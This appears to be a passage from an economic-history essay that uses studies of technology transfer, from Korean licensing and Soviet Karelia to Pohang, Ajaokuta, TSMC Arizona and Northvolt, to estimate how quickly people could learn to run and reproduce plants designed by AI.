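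The percentages in the table are differences in logarithms, which Choi and Shim read directly as percentages. This is accurate for small effects but understates large ones. Converted exactly, the effects after seven years are 84% for sales and 175% for revenue productivity. These estimates are very imprecise because the comparison includes only 38 cancelled contracts and 106 firms. The true effect on sales could plausibly be between about 15% and 195%. Choi and Shim dropped some firms from the comparison when they found another foreign partner after a cancellation, so the estimates for later years depend on even fewer firms.

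The productivity figure deserves particular caution. If a firm's revenue rises by 84% while its revenue per unit of input rises by 175%, it must be using about a third less input, which would be strange for a firm that had just expanded its production lines. Part of the mismatch may be because the two estimates come from different sets of observations, since many firms did not report how many people they employed. Revenue is also an awkward measure of productivity. A firm that can charge more because it makes a better product, or faces little competition, appears more productive even if it makes no more goods per worker.

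The cancellations may also have been less accidental than they appear. Korean firms themselves had to explain cancellations to the government, and might have preferred to blame their partners. Foreign firms might also have been quicker to abandon a weak customer. But the two groups of Korean firms had similar sales trends beforehand, and their foreign partners held similar numbers of patents. The firms that suffered cancellations did not lose government credit or help with exports afterward, so the gap doesn't seem to come from lost subsidies.

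### How Korean know-how spread

Firms without foreign contracts also benefited when their neighbours had them. Choi and Shim estimate that when the share of local firms in an industry with foreign technology rose by one percentage point, sales at the other local firms in that industry rose by 2.7%. With the same increase, a firm's chance of signing a new contract rose by 0.85 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 6% a year at the end of the programme.

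Comparing busy industrial towns with quiet ones would exaggerate these effects, because a boom could make firms both grow faster and buy more technology. Choi and Shim instead used decisions that large business groups made elsewhere. For example, Samsung owned electronics firms in both Suwon and Ulsan, 283 km apart. If its Suwon firms adopted foreign technology, this suggested a group-wide decision that would also raise adoption in Ulsan for reasons unrelated to Ulsan's economy. Choi and Shim could then measure the effect on other firms in Ulsan. The results could still be wrong if Samsung's expansion helped those firms in some other way, such as by giving them more orders. Choi and Shim try to adjust for the groups' sales, but such effects are harder to rule out than a difference between two matched firms.

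Know-how probably spread partly through workers who changed jobs. Engineers trained at POSCO moved to smaller steel mills and equipment makers nearby, which began producing machines that Korea had imported. Local suppliers accounted for 12% of POSCO's equipment spending in its first project and 35% by 1980. An economy that has to build its own machines needs its suppliers to learn too, because one well-trained plant is not enough if they can't make the parts for the next one.

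Heavy manufacturing grew from 6% to 13% of Korea's GDP during the programme. If the economy grew at its later long-run average of 8.5% a year, heavy manufacturing grew by about 23% a year, a doubling time of a little over three years. This estimate is rough because price changes also affect shares of GDP. The sector started small and could take workers and savings from the rest of the economy.

Foreign designs were only one of the causes. The government also provided cheap credit, built industrial estates, promoted exports and let exporters import materials without paying tariffs. Choi and Shim use a model of the economy to estimate that, without the technology subsidies, heavy manufacturing's share of GDP would eventually have been 27% lower. The sector would still have been substantial, although the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how firms decide whether to adopt technology.

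Foreign technology mattered less as Korea caught up. *From Adoption to Innovation* (Choi and Shim, 2026) estimates that its contribution to total factor productivity growth fell from 31% to 5% between 1973 and 2023. As the gap with the leading countries narrowed, each new contract brought smaller gains and cost more. If AI systems kept producing better designs, the gap might stay wide for much longer. But even at the start, when Korean firms had the most to learn, about two-thirds of productivity growth came from other sources.

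### North American Finns in Soviet Karelia

Before the Soviet Union helped to industrialise China, it had bought a great deal of Western technology. Between 1931 and 1933, one of its largest recruitment schemes brought more than 5,000 people of Finnish origin from the United States and Canada to Soviet Karelia, a heavily forested region on the Finnish border. Karelia's leaders, many of them exiles from Finland, wanted experienced loggers and mechanics who could teach local workers. The Great Depression had left many such workers unemployed.

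*The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* (Markevich and Santavirta, 2025) examines the wood industry, from logging to paper and furniture. Some logging camps already had a few tractors but still depended on horses because they were short of drivers and mechanics. The newcomers brought more tractors and trucks, along with people who could drive and repair them, and introduced better saws, axes and lifting gear. A typical training course included about 200 hours of theory and 600 hours of practice, and about 500 junior forestry managers had qualified by the end of 1935.

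Markevich and Santavirta compared wood enterprises within 15 km of a settlement that received North Americans with others elsewhere in Karelia and in the neighbouring Northern Region, which took no part in the scheme. Their records cover 384 enterprises between 1925 and 1938, with some years missing. Output per worker rose by about 62% more at enterprises near the newcomers. The difference appeared in 1933, one or two years after most of the North Americans arrived, and lasted until 1938, by which time many had gone home or fallen victim to Stalin's purges.

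The foreigners' own hard work can't explain much of this. They made up at most 8% of workers in Karelia's wood industry. If local workers had learned nothing, each foreigner would have had to produce nearly nine times as much as a local worker to raise the average by 62%. The gain also lasted after the foreigners were gone, which suggests that local workers had learned from them, although the industry also kept the machines.

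Markevich and Santavirta can't separate the effect of training from that of equipment. When they adjust for the value of capital per worker, the gain falls only from 62% to about 53%, which suggests that expensive machinery was not the main cause. But a better axe or saw may improve a logger's work without adding much to the recorded value of capital.

The newcomers did not choose where to work, but officials may have sent them to enterprises already likely to improve. Markevich and Santavirta address this by using restrictions that the Soviet secret police tried to impose on where foreigners could live. The police wanted to keep foreigners away from sensitive places, such as a canal that prisoners were building, for reasons largely unrelated to sawmills. Estimates based on these rules and on distance from the Finnish border suggest that output per worker roughly doubled. These estimates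 are less precise than the main one, but they provide no evidence that favourable placement inflated it.

The exact figure is uncertain for other reasons too. The records are missing for 1929 to 1931, just before the newcomers had their main effect. Output is measured in rubles at fixed 1926–27 prices, which avoids later price changes but may hide a fall in quality. Karelia also used forced labour, which official employment figures left out. Markevich and Santavirta adjust for distance from labour camps and for other policies, and without these adjustments the estimated effect is 40% smaller. Karelian industry as a whole showed no clear gain, and enterprises outside the wood industry may have lost resources for a time.

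The benefits were greater where local people were better able to learn. The scheme raised output per worker by about 39% in a district with average literacy, and by about 94% where literacy was 11 percentage points higher. The newcomers spoke Finnish, which speakers of Karelian and related languages could largely understand but most Russians could not. In districts with average literacy but no speakers of these languages, Markevich and Santavirta find essentially no gain. The exact numbers are uncertain because they come from dividing a modest sample into smaller groups, but it makes sense that instruction would fail if the pupils couldn't understand the instructor.

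### Designs without training

None of these studies includes factories that received only blueprints. In China, the Soviet machines came with the blueprints for using them. In Korea, blueprints and training usually came in the same deal, and firms bought equipment to go with them. Each comparison therefore measures the effect of a different combination of blueprints, machines and training.

| Comparison | What the recipients had | What the others had |
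|---|---|---|
| China, machines (Giorcelli and Li) | Soviet blueprints and machines | Old Chinese equipment |
| China, training (Giorcelli and Li) | Soviet blueprints, machines and training | Soviet blueprints and machines |
| Korea (Choi and Shim) | Foreign blueprints and training, plus equipment bought separately | Existing methods and whatever equipment they could buy |
| Karelia (Markevich and Santavirta) | Foreign specialists, tools and training | Existing methods and equipment |

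The Chinese plants that received machines but no training come closest to a test of designs without training. A plant with only the blueprints could hardly have done better than one with both blueprints and machines, so these plants' results give a rough upper limit for what designs alone would have achieved in the same conditions. The plants showed no measurable gain for two years, produced 12% more steel after seven, and had no lasting advantage.

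The limit applies to workers with little technical education, in an economy that rationed their materials and, after 1960, largely cut them off from foreign advice. A firm that already runs modern cement works could probably do far more with drawings for a better kiln, because its staff would understand the old kiln and could work out how the new one differed. The workers who received the Soviet blueprints had never seen plants like the ones in the drawings.

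Even where training came with the design, the gains took one or two years to appear in Karelia, about two in Chinese steel and four in Korea. The Chinese delay starts when the Soviet help arrived, while the Korean one starts when the contract was signed. Karelian loggers were also learning to use saws and tractors, whereas many Korean firms were building whole production lines. A forecaster who expects people to run plants designed by AI should therefore allow a year or more for them to learn, unless AI systems could teach much faster than the Soviet, Japanese and Finnish-speaking instructors did.

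## Turnkey and assisted plants that worked

Comparing groups of factories shows how much foreign help added, but not how long a single large project takes from contract to full output. Four well-known projects give some idea of that time: the Pohang steelworks and the Ulsan shipyard in South Korea, the Togliatti car plant in the Soviet Union, and the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Each buyer relied on foreign designs for something it had never built on that scale, and each got a working plant.

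| | Pohang | Ulsan | Togliatti | Barakah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main contract | December 1969 | September 1971 | August 1966 | December 2009 |
| Groundbreaking | April 1970 | March 1972 | January 1967 | July 2012 (first concrete) |
| First output | June 1973 | October 1974 | April 1970 | August 2020 |
| Full rated output | Late 1973 | No clear date | About 1974 | December 2020 (first reactor), September 2024 (all four) |
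| Buyer's own design | Mid-1980s | Early 1980s | 1977 | None so far |
| Contract to first output | 3.5 years | 3.1 years | 3.7 years | 10.7 years |

First output means molten iron at Pohang, a delivered tanker at Ulsan, cars at Togliatti and electricity at Barakah. The dates for the buyer's own design are harder to compare because Pohang's owner built a second steelworks, while the firms at Ulsan and Togliatti designed a new product, which is a much smaller job than designing the plant that makes it.

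### Pohang

In the 1960s, South Korea had no integrated steelworks, a single site that turns iron ore into finished steel. None of the founding staff of POSCO, the state-backed steel company, had ever seen one, according to *Technological Learning from Japan in the Construction of Pohang Steelworks* (Abe, 2025).

The first attempt to build the plant failed. In October 1967 the government signed a contract with a consortium of American and European firms for a steelworks that would make 600,000 tonnes of steel a year. New blast furnaces elsewhere were already making at least a million tonnes each. The plan also left out coke ovens, so Korea would have had to import all its coke. The World Bank advised postponing the project because the steel would cost far more than imports. Lenders lost interest, and the consortium pulled out in the autumn of 1969. Counting from that first contract, Pohang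 took five years and eight months to produce iron, not three and a half years.

Some of the work from those two years proved useful. Three Japanese steelmakers had helped the Koreans check the consortium's draft design and had found more than a hundred problems. One of them, Fuji Steel, also took eight POSCO trainees into its works for about five months, where they sat beside the plant managers and attended their morning meetings. When the consortium's plan collapsed, people with this experience helped write a new one for a works of 1.03 million tonnes, and the Japanese firms agreed to support it. Much of the money came from funds that Japan had promised Korea in 1965, when the two countries restored relations.

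The Japanese group delivered the basic design in March 1970, three months after signing the contract. It was less advanced than the Koreans had wanted, with smaller steelmaking vessels and no continuous casting, which accounted for under 6% of Japan's own steel at the time. Funds were limited, and the Japanese engineers thought beginners would struggle with the newest and largest equipment. An AI system designing a plant for inexperienced staff might also have to choose a less advanced design that they could run.

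Japanese firms supplied most of the machinery, including the blast furnace, although the plate mill came from Austria. At the strip mill, which rolls steel into thin sheet, even the anchor bolts and the steel for the building came from Japan, and problems with import procedures often delayed them. Korean companies did the construction there, and four Japanese supervisors on site showed them how.

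Abe describes the arrangement as a "modified turnkey" contract. The suppliers guaranteed their equipment, but POSCO hired the builders and managed the whole project. POSCO believed the government's earlier demand for a full turnkey contract had overburdened the consortium's lead company. The rules on Japanese aid also required Korea's procurement agency to run the tenders, so the Japanese group could not buy everything itself. POSCO's staff therefore had to learn how the parts of the steelworks fitted together as they built it.

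POSCO built the works in roughly the reverse order of production, opening its plate mill in July 1972 and its strip mill that October, before it had a blast furnace. The strip mill could roll imported steel slabs, which brought in money early. According to POSCO's own chronology, the blast furnace produced its first molten iron on 9 June 1973. Lee and Lee (2009), in *Case Study of POSCO*, report that construction had fallen three months behind schedule, but that crews working around the clock finished it a month early.

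The Korea Times (2011) reports that the works reached full production in four months, eight months sooner than expected. Lee and Lee give operating rates of 44.5% for 1973 and 114% for 1974. The works started in June 1973, so if the 1973 rate compares output with a full year's capacity, the works averaged about 80% of its rated output for the rest of that year.

POSCO kept training staff long after the plant opened. Between 1968 and 1979, a total of 1,513 employees took courses abroad, and the company encouraged them to teach their colleagues when they returned. That total includes staff for the later expansions, so the first phase needed fewer.

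### Ulsan

Hyundai was a construction company when it decided to build supertankers. The largest ship built in Korea until then could carry 17,000 tonnes, and Hyundai's first order was for two tankers of 260,000 tonnes each. In September 1971 it hired A&P Appledore, a new British consultancy, to design the shipyard. The Scottish shipbuilder Scott Lithgow supplied the ship drawings.

Hyundai built the yard and the first two tankers at the same time. Work on the first tanker began in March 1973, about a year after groundbreaking, when the yard was still missing its largest cranes. Workers got a fifty-ton section of the bow to the bottom of a dock twelve metres deep by easing it down a ramp on a trailer, with a bulldozer holding it back from behind.

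Hyundai bought its two biggest cranes from West Germany, welding machines from Sweden and Spain, and presses from Britain, mostly with loans from the same countries. Steel plate came from Japan because the Pohang steelworks was not yet finished.

Scott Lithgow planned to train 54 Hyundai managers and foremen in Scotland for 26 weeks. On arrival, the first group bought the largest photocopier they could find and copied the ship drawings, planning documents and shop-floor instructions. But the drawings used imperial units, while the Koreans worked in metric, and Song notes in *Growth and Technological Development of the Korean Shipbuilding Industry* that few Korean technicians could read imported plans at all. When Hyundai tried to join the front and back sections of its first tanker, they didn't fit, whereas Scott Lithgow had joined the two halves of one of its own tankers at the first attempt,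 while they were afloat in tidal water.

Know-how reached Hyundai mainly through foreign managers and through Korean employees sent abroad, according to *International Transfer of Tacit Knowledge* (2020). The yard's first president was a Danish shipbuilder who brought four Danish engineers with him. Hyundai also opened a training centre, which had taught 3,636 people by late 1975. The Japanese shipbuilder Kawasaki later supplied another tanker design and further training. Workers still had to find out a great deal for themselves, and Song cites a count of 104 on-site experiments before the first two ships were built.

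Hyundai Heavy Industries' *Our Heritage* puts the time from groundbreaking to the completion of the yard and both tankers at two years and three months. That count is generous. Trouble installing the machinery delayed delivery of the first tanker from July to October 1974, and the customer refused the second because it was late and the tanker market had collapsed. Quality took longer, with the share of Hyundai's work that passed inspection rising from 38.1% in 1973 to 84.1% in 1976, a level Song describes as close to the standard in developed countries.

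It is hard to say when the yard reached its full rated output. Engineering, Chemical and Marine Press' *Hyundai Commissions to Challenge Japan's Position as Far East VLCC Builder* gave its planned capacity as up to six tankers a year of about 300,000 tonnes each, or 1.8 million tonnes of carrying capacity. After the oil price rises of 1973–74, hardly anyone wanted large tankers, and Hyundai turned to cargo ships. MarineLink's *HHI* reports that it delivered 231 ships, totalling just over 10 million tonnes, in the ten years after its first delivery. That is about a million tonnes a year, a little over half the original rating, even though Hyundai had added more docks. Cargo ships take more work per tonne than tankers, so the yard wasn't necessarily half idle. But a shortage of customers clearly limited its output more than a shortage of skill did.

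The pace was also dangerous. Employees worked sixteen-hour days, and 34 people died in accidents at the yard in 1973 alone. A shipbuilder with the same drawings and stricter safety rules would probably have taken longer.

### Togliatti

In August 1966, the Soviet Union signed an agreement with the Italian carmaker Fiat for a plant on the Volga that would make about 660,000 cars a year. Fiat supplied the car, a version of its 124, helped design the plant, trained Soviet staff in Turin, and sent specialists to the site. Many of the machine tools came from Western Europe.

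The first cars came off the line in April 1970, later than Soviet planners had hoped, because construction and equipment deliveries had fallen behind. The plant then took about four years to reach full capacity, compared with four months at Pohang. This difference is weak evidence of a difference in workers' skill, because builders were still adding production lines at Togliatti after the first cars appeared.

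The design also had to change, because the Fiat 124 was too delicate for Soviet roads. Engineers strengthened the body, raised the car and replaced the rear disc brakes with drums, which worked better in dirt. In 1977 the plant began making the Niva, an off-road car of its own design that still used many parts from the Fiat-based models.

### Barakah

The UAE had no nuclear power industry in December 2009, when it ordered four reactors from a consortium led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation. Korean companies supplied the design and most of the heavy components, and Emirati operators trained in South Korea. The first reactor was due to start producing electricity in 2017 but did not do so until August 2020.

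Construction caused only part of the delay. Builders had largely finished the first reactor by spring 2018, but the operating company needed more time to prepare its staff and satisfy the nuclear regulator, which did not grant a licence until February 2020. The design was also new, with no reactor of this type running anywhere when the UAE signed the contract. Emirati staff were supposed to gain experience at the first one in South Korea, but it was delayed after investigators found forged safety certificates for some of its cables.

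The first reactor entered commercial service in April 2021, more than eleven years after the contract. The others followed in March 2022, February 2023 and September 2024, an average of a little over a year apart, because the consortium had been building all four at once.

### Running a plant and reproducing it

Buyers learn to run a foreign plant much faster than they learn to build another without help. Abe explains that they tend to learn the stages of a plant project in reverse. They first help with the trial run, then take over construction, and only much later design a plant themselves.

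POSCO could run an integrated steelworks by the end of 1973. It expanded Pohang with Japanese advice, and the second phase took 18 months to build, less than half as long as the first. But it did not start building a steelworks largely on its own until the mid-1980s, when it began its second site, at Gwangyang. Even then, it asked foreign firms to check the basic plan. By this measure, POSCO took roughly fifteen years from the Japanese contract to learn to reproduce the plant, about four times as long as it took to learn to run it.

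POSCO was taught unusually well. The Japanese design report specified the equipment and, for important items, explained the assumptions and calculations behind each choice. Abe finds that these explanations helped POSCO's engineers when they later did the basic design for expansions themselves. By contrast, Turkey's engineers learned to run the steelworks built there between the late 1950s and early 1970s, but the country had to go back to foreign suppliers for every expansion and every new works.

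A company that can design a plant may still be unable to make the machines in it. According to Lee and Lee, Korean suppliers' share of POSCO's equipment rose from an initial 12% to 63% by the fourth phase at Gwangyang, so the imported share fell from 88% to 37%. At the lower share, the same foreign factories could equip about 2.4 times as many plants of similar value. An AI system could perhaps have done the design work that POSCO's engineers spent fifteen years learning, but Korea would still have needed workshops able to make the rolling mills and cranes.

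Shipbuilding followed a similar path. For its first five years, Hyundai imported every ship design. It set up a basic design office in 1978, bought more design technology from Germany, Denmark and Canada between 1979 and 1983, and only then began to develop its own standard ships. It made its first marine engine in 1979. When Daewoo and Samsung entered the industry in the late 1970s, they also brought in European firms, even though Hyundai already had experience building ships in Korea.

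The Soviet Union designed its own car within seven years of opening the Togliatti plant, but when it built the huge Kama truck works in the 1970s, it again bought much of the equipment from the West. South Korea's nuclear industry got further, though slowly. Its first power reactor, which an American company built under a turnkey contract, opened in 1978. Thirty-one years later, Korean firms won the contract to build the Barakah nuclear plant.

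A broader survey of Korean manufacturers suggests that some improvements come much sooner. In 1991, the Korea Development Bank asked companies how they were using technologies they had imported since 1980. Suh (2015) reports the results in *Adoption of Foreign Technologies in Korean Manufacturing Firms*.

| Time since import | Still relying on the supplier | Absorbed by own engineers | Improved or developed further |
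|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 year | 52% | 31% | 17% |
| About 2 years | 32% | 48% | 20% |
| 3–5 years | 11% | 51% | 38% |
| Roughly 5–10 years | 8% | 43% | 49% |

Most firms could manage without constant help after two years, but only about half of the oldest technologies had led to improvements. The rows cover different technologies because the survey didn't follow the same ones over time. The companies judged their own progress, and those that had abandoned a technology may have been less likely to reply. Improving one product or process is also far easier than reproducing a steelworks, so these figures can't replace the fifteen-year figure from POSCO.

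### Why these plants may be unusually fast

Pohang and Ulsan are famous because they succeeded against expectations. They show that an inexperienced company could go from contract to first output in three or four years, but not how often this happened. The Soviet-built steel plants in China are better evidence of typical results, because they include projects that went wrong.

These projects also had advantages that the dates in the table don't show. The Korean government subsidised the roads, railways, port and water supply for POSCO's plant at Pohang. Togliatti stood beside a large hydroelectric dam that had opened in the 1950s. Hyundai's site at Ulsan was a beach next to a fishing village, but the company already had experienced engineers and construction crews. The UAE had a modern power grid for Barakah to feed. A plant without these advantages might have to wait for a road or a power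 line before it could start up.

But a plant can start production in less than three years. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from bare ground to its first cars in less than a year.

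## Transfers that failed, stalled or ran late

### Ajaokuta

In July 1979 Nigeria signed a contract with the Soviet company Tiajpromexport for a steelworks at Ajaokuta, on the River Niger. The first phase was to make 1.3 million tonnes of steel a year, slightly more than Pohang's first phase, using the same sequence of coke ovens, blast furnace, steelmaking vessels and rolling mills. Ajaokuta's blast furnace has never produced iron, whereas Pohang's did so three and a half years after its main contract.

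*Technology Policy and Practice in Africa*, edited by Ogbu, Oyeyinka and Mlawa (1995), contains a detailed history of the project. The Soviet company supplied the working drawings and equipment, and was to install the equipment. Nigeria had to arrange almost everything else, including the foundations, river port, railways, housing, and supplies of ore and coal.

Nigeria divided the work on the foundations and buildings among three groups of West European firms. ThisDay's *Steeling Nigeria's Future or Repeating Old Mistakes?* (2026) dates the start of construction to 1979, but the builders did not have their full workforce on site until mid-1981. They were due to finish within 54 months of November 1980. One group stopped in December 1983, and by August 1984 a second was doing only finishing work. The money set aside for the work had run out, partly because a change in pay rules had raised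 some wages by 196% or more. It took over two years to agree on a new price formula, and the estimated cost of this part of the project rose from 838 million naira to 1,484 million. Builders returned in late 1986 and stopped again within months.

Two of Ajaokuta's rolling mills, which shape steel into bars and wire, did start work. *Successes and Failures of Industrial Policies in Nigeria* (Salihu, 2023) reports that they rolled about 136,000 tonnes between 1985 and 1987, roughly a tenth of their capacity. They used billets (bars of semi-finished steel) bought from elsewhere, and the money for these ran out. Pohang had also begun by rolling imported steel, but its blast furnace followed within a year. Ajaokuta has never made its own steel commercially, but it has rolled steel, so the frequent reports in Nigerian newspapers that it has never produced commercial steel are only partly true.

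When Salihu visited in 2020–21, the blast furnace was reportedly 99% complete, the steelmaking shop 90% and the coke ovens 89%. A steelworks that is 98% complete may still produce nothing, because the furnace can't run without coke and the steelmaking shop needs iron from the furnace.

The Ajaokuta steel plant remained idle in 2026. *FG nears $2bn Ajaokuta Steel revival deal with Chinese investor* (Usim, 2026) reports that the steel minister wanted $1.5–2 billion to revive it and hoped to sign an agreement with a Chinese company by the end of the year. *Senator Natasha renews call to revive Ajaokuta steel plant* (Mbachii, 2026) reports that four European ambassadors visited the area in October but could not get into the plant.

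In December the minister announced that an investor was willing to provide up to $2 billion, according to ThisDay's *Audu, Ododo Inspect Ajaokuta Steel Mill* (2026). He said the investor had inspected the plant for three weeks and found it in good condition. The government had not yet secured the money. In the same statement the minister asked local people to vote for the president in 2027, so his account of the inspection deserves some caution. Tiajpromexport had also found the plant well preserved in 2000, when it estimated that refurbishing and starting the first phase would cost $460 million.

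### Why Ajaokuta never made steel

The builders stopped because Nigeria, which depended on oil exports, ran short of money when its oil income fell sharply in the early 1980s. But lack of money is a poor explanation for the next forty years. allAfrica's *Ajaokuta Steel Complex* (2026) puts total spending at $8–10 billion, which may be too high, because Salihu gives a similar sum for all of Nigeria's state steel companies together. Even so, the $460 million that the works supposedly needed in 2000 was small by comparison.

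Corruption probably accounts for some of the difference. A former steel minister said that officials had funnelled money from Ajaokuta to the ruling party around 1980, and a 2003 report from the American embassy described inflated contracts and large kickbacks. Two failed deals with private companies also help explain why nobody finished the plant after the builders left. In 2003 the government handed the works to an American energy company that had never run a steel plant. It cancelled that deal the next year and brought in an Indian-owned firm, whose deal it ended in 2008 and which a presidential panel accused of stripping equipment. An agreement in 2016 returned the works to government control, but the firm's owners pursued further claims, which Nigeria settled for $496 million in September 2022.

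Even if the builders had finished on time, the furnace would have had no ore. The mine at Itakpe is only about 60 km away, but Ogbu and colleagues note that Nigeria did not award contracts for the ore-processing plant and the connecting railway until 1987, two years after steelmaking was due to begin. The railway opened in 2020. The works also needed imported coal, because Nigeria's coal either doesn't form coke or contains too much ash and sulphur. The government had shelved the railway that would have brought the imports from the coast.

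Even if Ajaokuta had opened, it might well have run far below capacity. German and Austrian firms completed Nigeria's other large steelworks, Delta Steel, in January 1982, a little over four years after signing the contract. Salihu reports that it then ran for about 25 years at less than 20% of capacity, mainly because it lacked raw materials.

Neither a blast furnace nor Delta Steel's gas-based process could run entirely on Nigerian materials. Some critics blame the choice of a blast furnace, which needs coking coal, because Nigeria had none and was burning off natural gas as waste. Delta Steel used natural gas, but it needed richer ore than Nigeria's mines could cheaply supply. South Korea had the same problem and imported both ore and coking coal, which was practical because Pohang is on the coast, whereas Ajaokuta is far inland. A 1974 study estimated site and infrastructure costs at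 748 million naira for Ajaokuta and 599 million for Onitsha, further down the river. Ogbu and colleagues suggest that the government rejected Onitsha because it lay in the region that had tried to secede during the recent civil war.

The planners also misjudged demand. Tiajpromexport had recommended making both flat sheets and long products such as bars. Nigeria chose only long products for the first phase, when existing and planned mills would together be able to make about three times as many as the country was expected to need.

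The furnace never got far enough to need skilled operators, so a shortage of them can't have been the immediate cause, though it might have caused trouble later. In 1987 the main departments had about 1,800 staff, while the plan called for more than 7,700 workers below executive level. Many of those who trained in the Soviet Union never understood Russian well, and some waited over a decade for the plant to open.

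Inexperience harmed the project earlier, in its management. An opinion article, Africa Briefing's *Ajaokuta $115bn GDP claim challenged*, argues that Ajaokuta failed because of poor management, not lack of funding. That explains the missing railway, which should have been ordered years before the furnace, better than it explains what happened in 1983, when the builders ran out of money. Tiajpromexport had also worked on the Bhilai and Bokaro steelworks in India, which started late but did make steel, so the Soviet designs were probably not the main problem. The best explanation is that Nigeria took on coordinating a mine, two railways, a port and three sets of builders without an organisation able to do it. Falling oil income then stopped the work, and corruption made it harder to restart.

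### The Morogoro shoe factory

Shoe factories are much simpler than steelworks, but the Morogoro shoe factory in Tanzania did little better. The World Bank financed it in the 1970s, and it had modern machines and plenty of workers. Planners expected it to make 4 million pairs a year and export about three-quarters of them to Europe. The economist William Easterly writes in *The Elusive Quest for Growth* (2001) that it never used more than about 4% of its capacity, or roughly 160,000 pairs a year. Production ended in 1990.

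The Morogoro factory building had aluminium walls and no ventilation, which made it unsuitable for the climate. Machines broke down, and the factory needed foreign currency to buy spare parts. Tanzania was so short of foreign currency in the early 1980s that much of its industry ran at around a third of capacity or less. That shortage would have hurt any factory, but Morogoro did far worse than most, and accounts of the project also mention poor management and theft.

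Weak export demand doesn't explain the result either. The plan was to sell about a million pairs a year to Tanzanians, so the factory could have sold six times its best output without exporting anything. But failing to export made the other problems worse, since exports would have paid for the spare parts.

### Cotton mills around 1910

By 1910, entrepreneurs around the world could buy a complete cotton mill from Britain. Firms in Lancashire sold the spinning machines and looms, supplied building plans, and sent people to install the equipment and help run it. In *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987), Gregory Clark compared mills in different countries and found very large differences in how many workers they used.

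Output per worker in a mill is the product of two numbers:

output per worker = output per machine × machines per worker.

Clark found that output per machine was similar almost everywhere, once he allowed for the type of yarn and cloth, but the number of machines each worker looked after varied widely. One New England worker did as much as 1.5 British workers, 2.3 German workers, or nearly six workers in Greece, Japan, India or China. Indian wages were about a sixth of British wages, but Indian mills needed about four times as many workers for the same output, so their labour cost per yard of cloth was about two-thirds of Britain's.

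Clark argued that cheap labour could not fully explain the extra workers. He accepted that it could explain some of them, since mills with cheap labour had less reason to economise on it, but the extra workers should then have got noticeably more cloth out of each machine, and they didn't.

Clark also doubted that skill was the cause. Immigrants from poor countries soon tended as many machines in New England as American workers did, which suggests that a lack of ability or long training had not held them back at home. He rejected management as the explanation because many Indian mills employed managers from Lancashire and still used far more workers than mills in Britain. He concluded that local customs about how hard people should work made the difference.

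The evidence about immigrants is weaker than it looks, because a Polish worker who moved to Massachusetts also got a new foreman, better cotton and a different system of pay, any of which could have caused a sudden improvement. The business historian Mira Wilkins replied that Clark had dismissed management too quickly. A few managers from Lancashire could not bring the supervisors, suppliers and working practices that had made them effective at home.

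A later experiment partly supports Wilkins. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave randomly chosen textile plants near Mumbai five months of help from management consultants. Productivity rose by about 17% in the first year because the plants had fewer defects and wasted less. The gain is substantial but much smaller than a fourfold gap, and the experiment took place in a different century.

Clark's explanation also has some support from Bombay, where millworkers went on strike in the 1920s against plans to give each of them more machines. They had good reason to resist, because fewer workers per machine meant fewer jobs. Low output per worker there reflected a conflict over jobs and pay as much as a custom about effort. Whatever its cause, low output per worker wasn't permanent, since Japanese mills used about as many workers per machine as Indian ones in 1910 but far fewer by the late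 1930s.

The Indian mills ran their machines at close to normal speed, so they did not fail in the same sense as Ajaokuta. They reached working capacity by employing more people, without matching British output per worker. Hiring more people helps less in industries where a mistake ruins the product, such as jet engine manufacturing.

### The Spey engine

In December 1975, China bought a licence from Rolls-Royce to make the Spey, a jet engine that powered British fighter aircraft. The deal included drawings, manufacturing instructions, training and a batch of finished engines. By 1980, engines assembled at a factory in Xi'an had passed tests in China and Britain, but they still relied on British parts. China did not approve a fully domestic version, the WS-9, until about 2003, roughly 28 years after it bought the licence.

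China put little effort into the project for much of that time. It had no aircraft ready for the engine, and the government cut military spending around 1980. The first aircraft designed around the Spey, the JH-7 fighter-bomber, did not fly until December 1988, and it used imported engines. Work on a domestic version picked up again in the late 1990s, when the air force wanted more of these aircraft. The periods of serious work probably add up to around ten years, so 28 years is too high an estimate of how long it takes to learn to make an engine from its drawings.

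Even ten years is a long time for a factory that had the full design. The main technical difficulty was making the materials. A drawing can specify a turbine blade's alloy and exact dimensions, but the blade will still fail if the foundry can't cast that alloy without tiny flaws. Xi'an depended on Chinese foundries and forges that had to learn such work themselves. An assembler can import the difficult parts instead, which is why the first engines appeared so much sooner.

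### TSMC in Arizona and Northvolt in Sweden

Rich countries have trouble with new factories too. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. Construction began in 2021. In July 2023 the company postponed production to 2025, saying that Arizona did not have enough workers experienced in installing its equipment. It brought in specialists from Taiwan, which led to a dispute with local unions.

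Production began in the last quarter of 2024, ahead of the revised date and arguably on the original schedule. TSMC reported that the factory's yield, the share of chips that worked, was comparable to that of similar factories in Taiwan. The company had sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for training and was copying a process it already ran there.

The delays were therefore mainly in building and equipping the factory, not in learning to make the chips. TSMC's chief executive also blamed permits and unfamiliar regulations. The company's factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took about two years and eight months from the start of construction to production, roughly a year less than the one in Arizona. Kumamoto makes older types of chip, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that local builders and rules can matter even when the same company is in charge. A shortage of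 money never seriously threatened the Arizona project, since TSMC was highly profitable and received American subsidies.

Northvolt, a Swedish start-up founded in 2016 to make batteries for European carmakers, had no such parent company. It bought much of its machinery from Asian suppliers and hired engineers who had worked for Asian battery makers, but it developed its own cells and had never run a large factory. Its plant at Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, made its first cell in December 2021. In 2023 the plant produced less than 1% of its planned annual capacity of 16 gigawatt-hours.

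BMW cancelled an order with Northvolt worth about €2 billion in June 2024 after delays. Northvolt had raised around $15 billion in investment, loans and public support, but it had only about $30 million in cash when it filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States that November. It went bankrupt in Sweden in March 2025, and the American company Lyten agreed to buy most of the remaining business that August.

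Northvolt ran out of money mainly because it could not make enough good batteries. At a price of about $100 per kilowatt-hour, a plant running at half its planned capacity would have sold batteries worth around $800 million a year, and one running at 1% would have sold $16 million worth. The company was also spending heavily on several other projects before its first factory worked. Falling battery prices and weaker demand for electric cars then made investors less willing to wait.

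More money might still have saved Northvolt. Its output was rising in 2024, and slow starts are common in the battery industry. The Korean company LG also had low yields at first in its Polish battery factory, but it could cover the losses while its staff fixed the problems. Northvolt's technical problems meant it needed more money, and it ran short before it could solve them.

### Causes of failure

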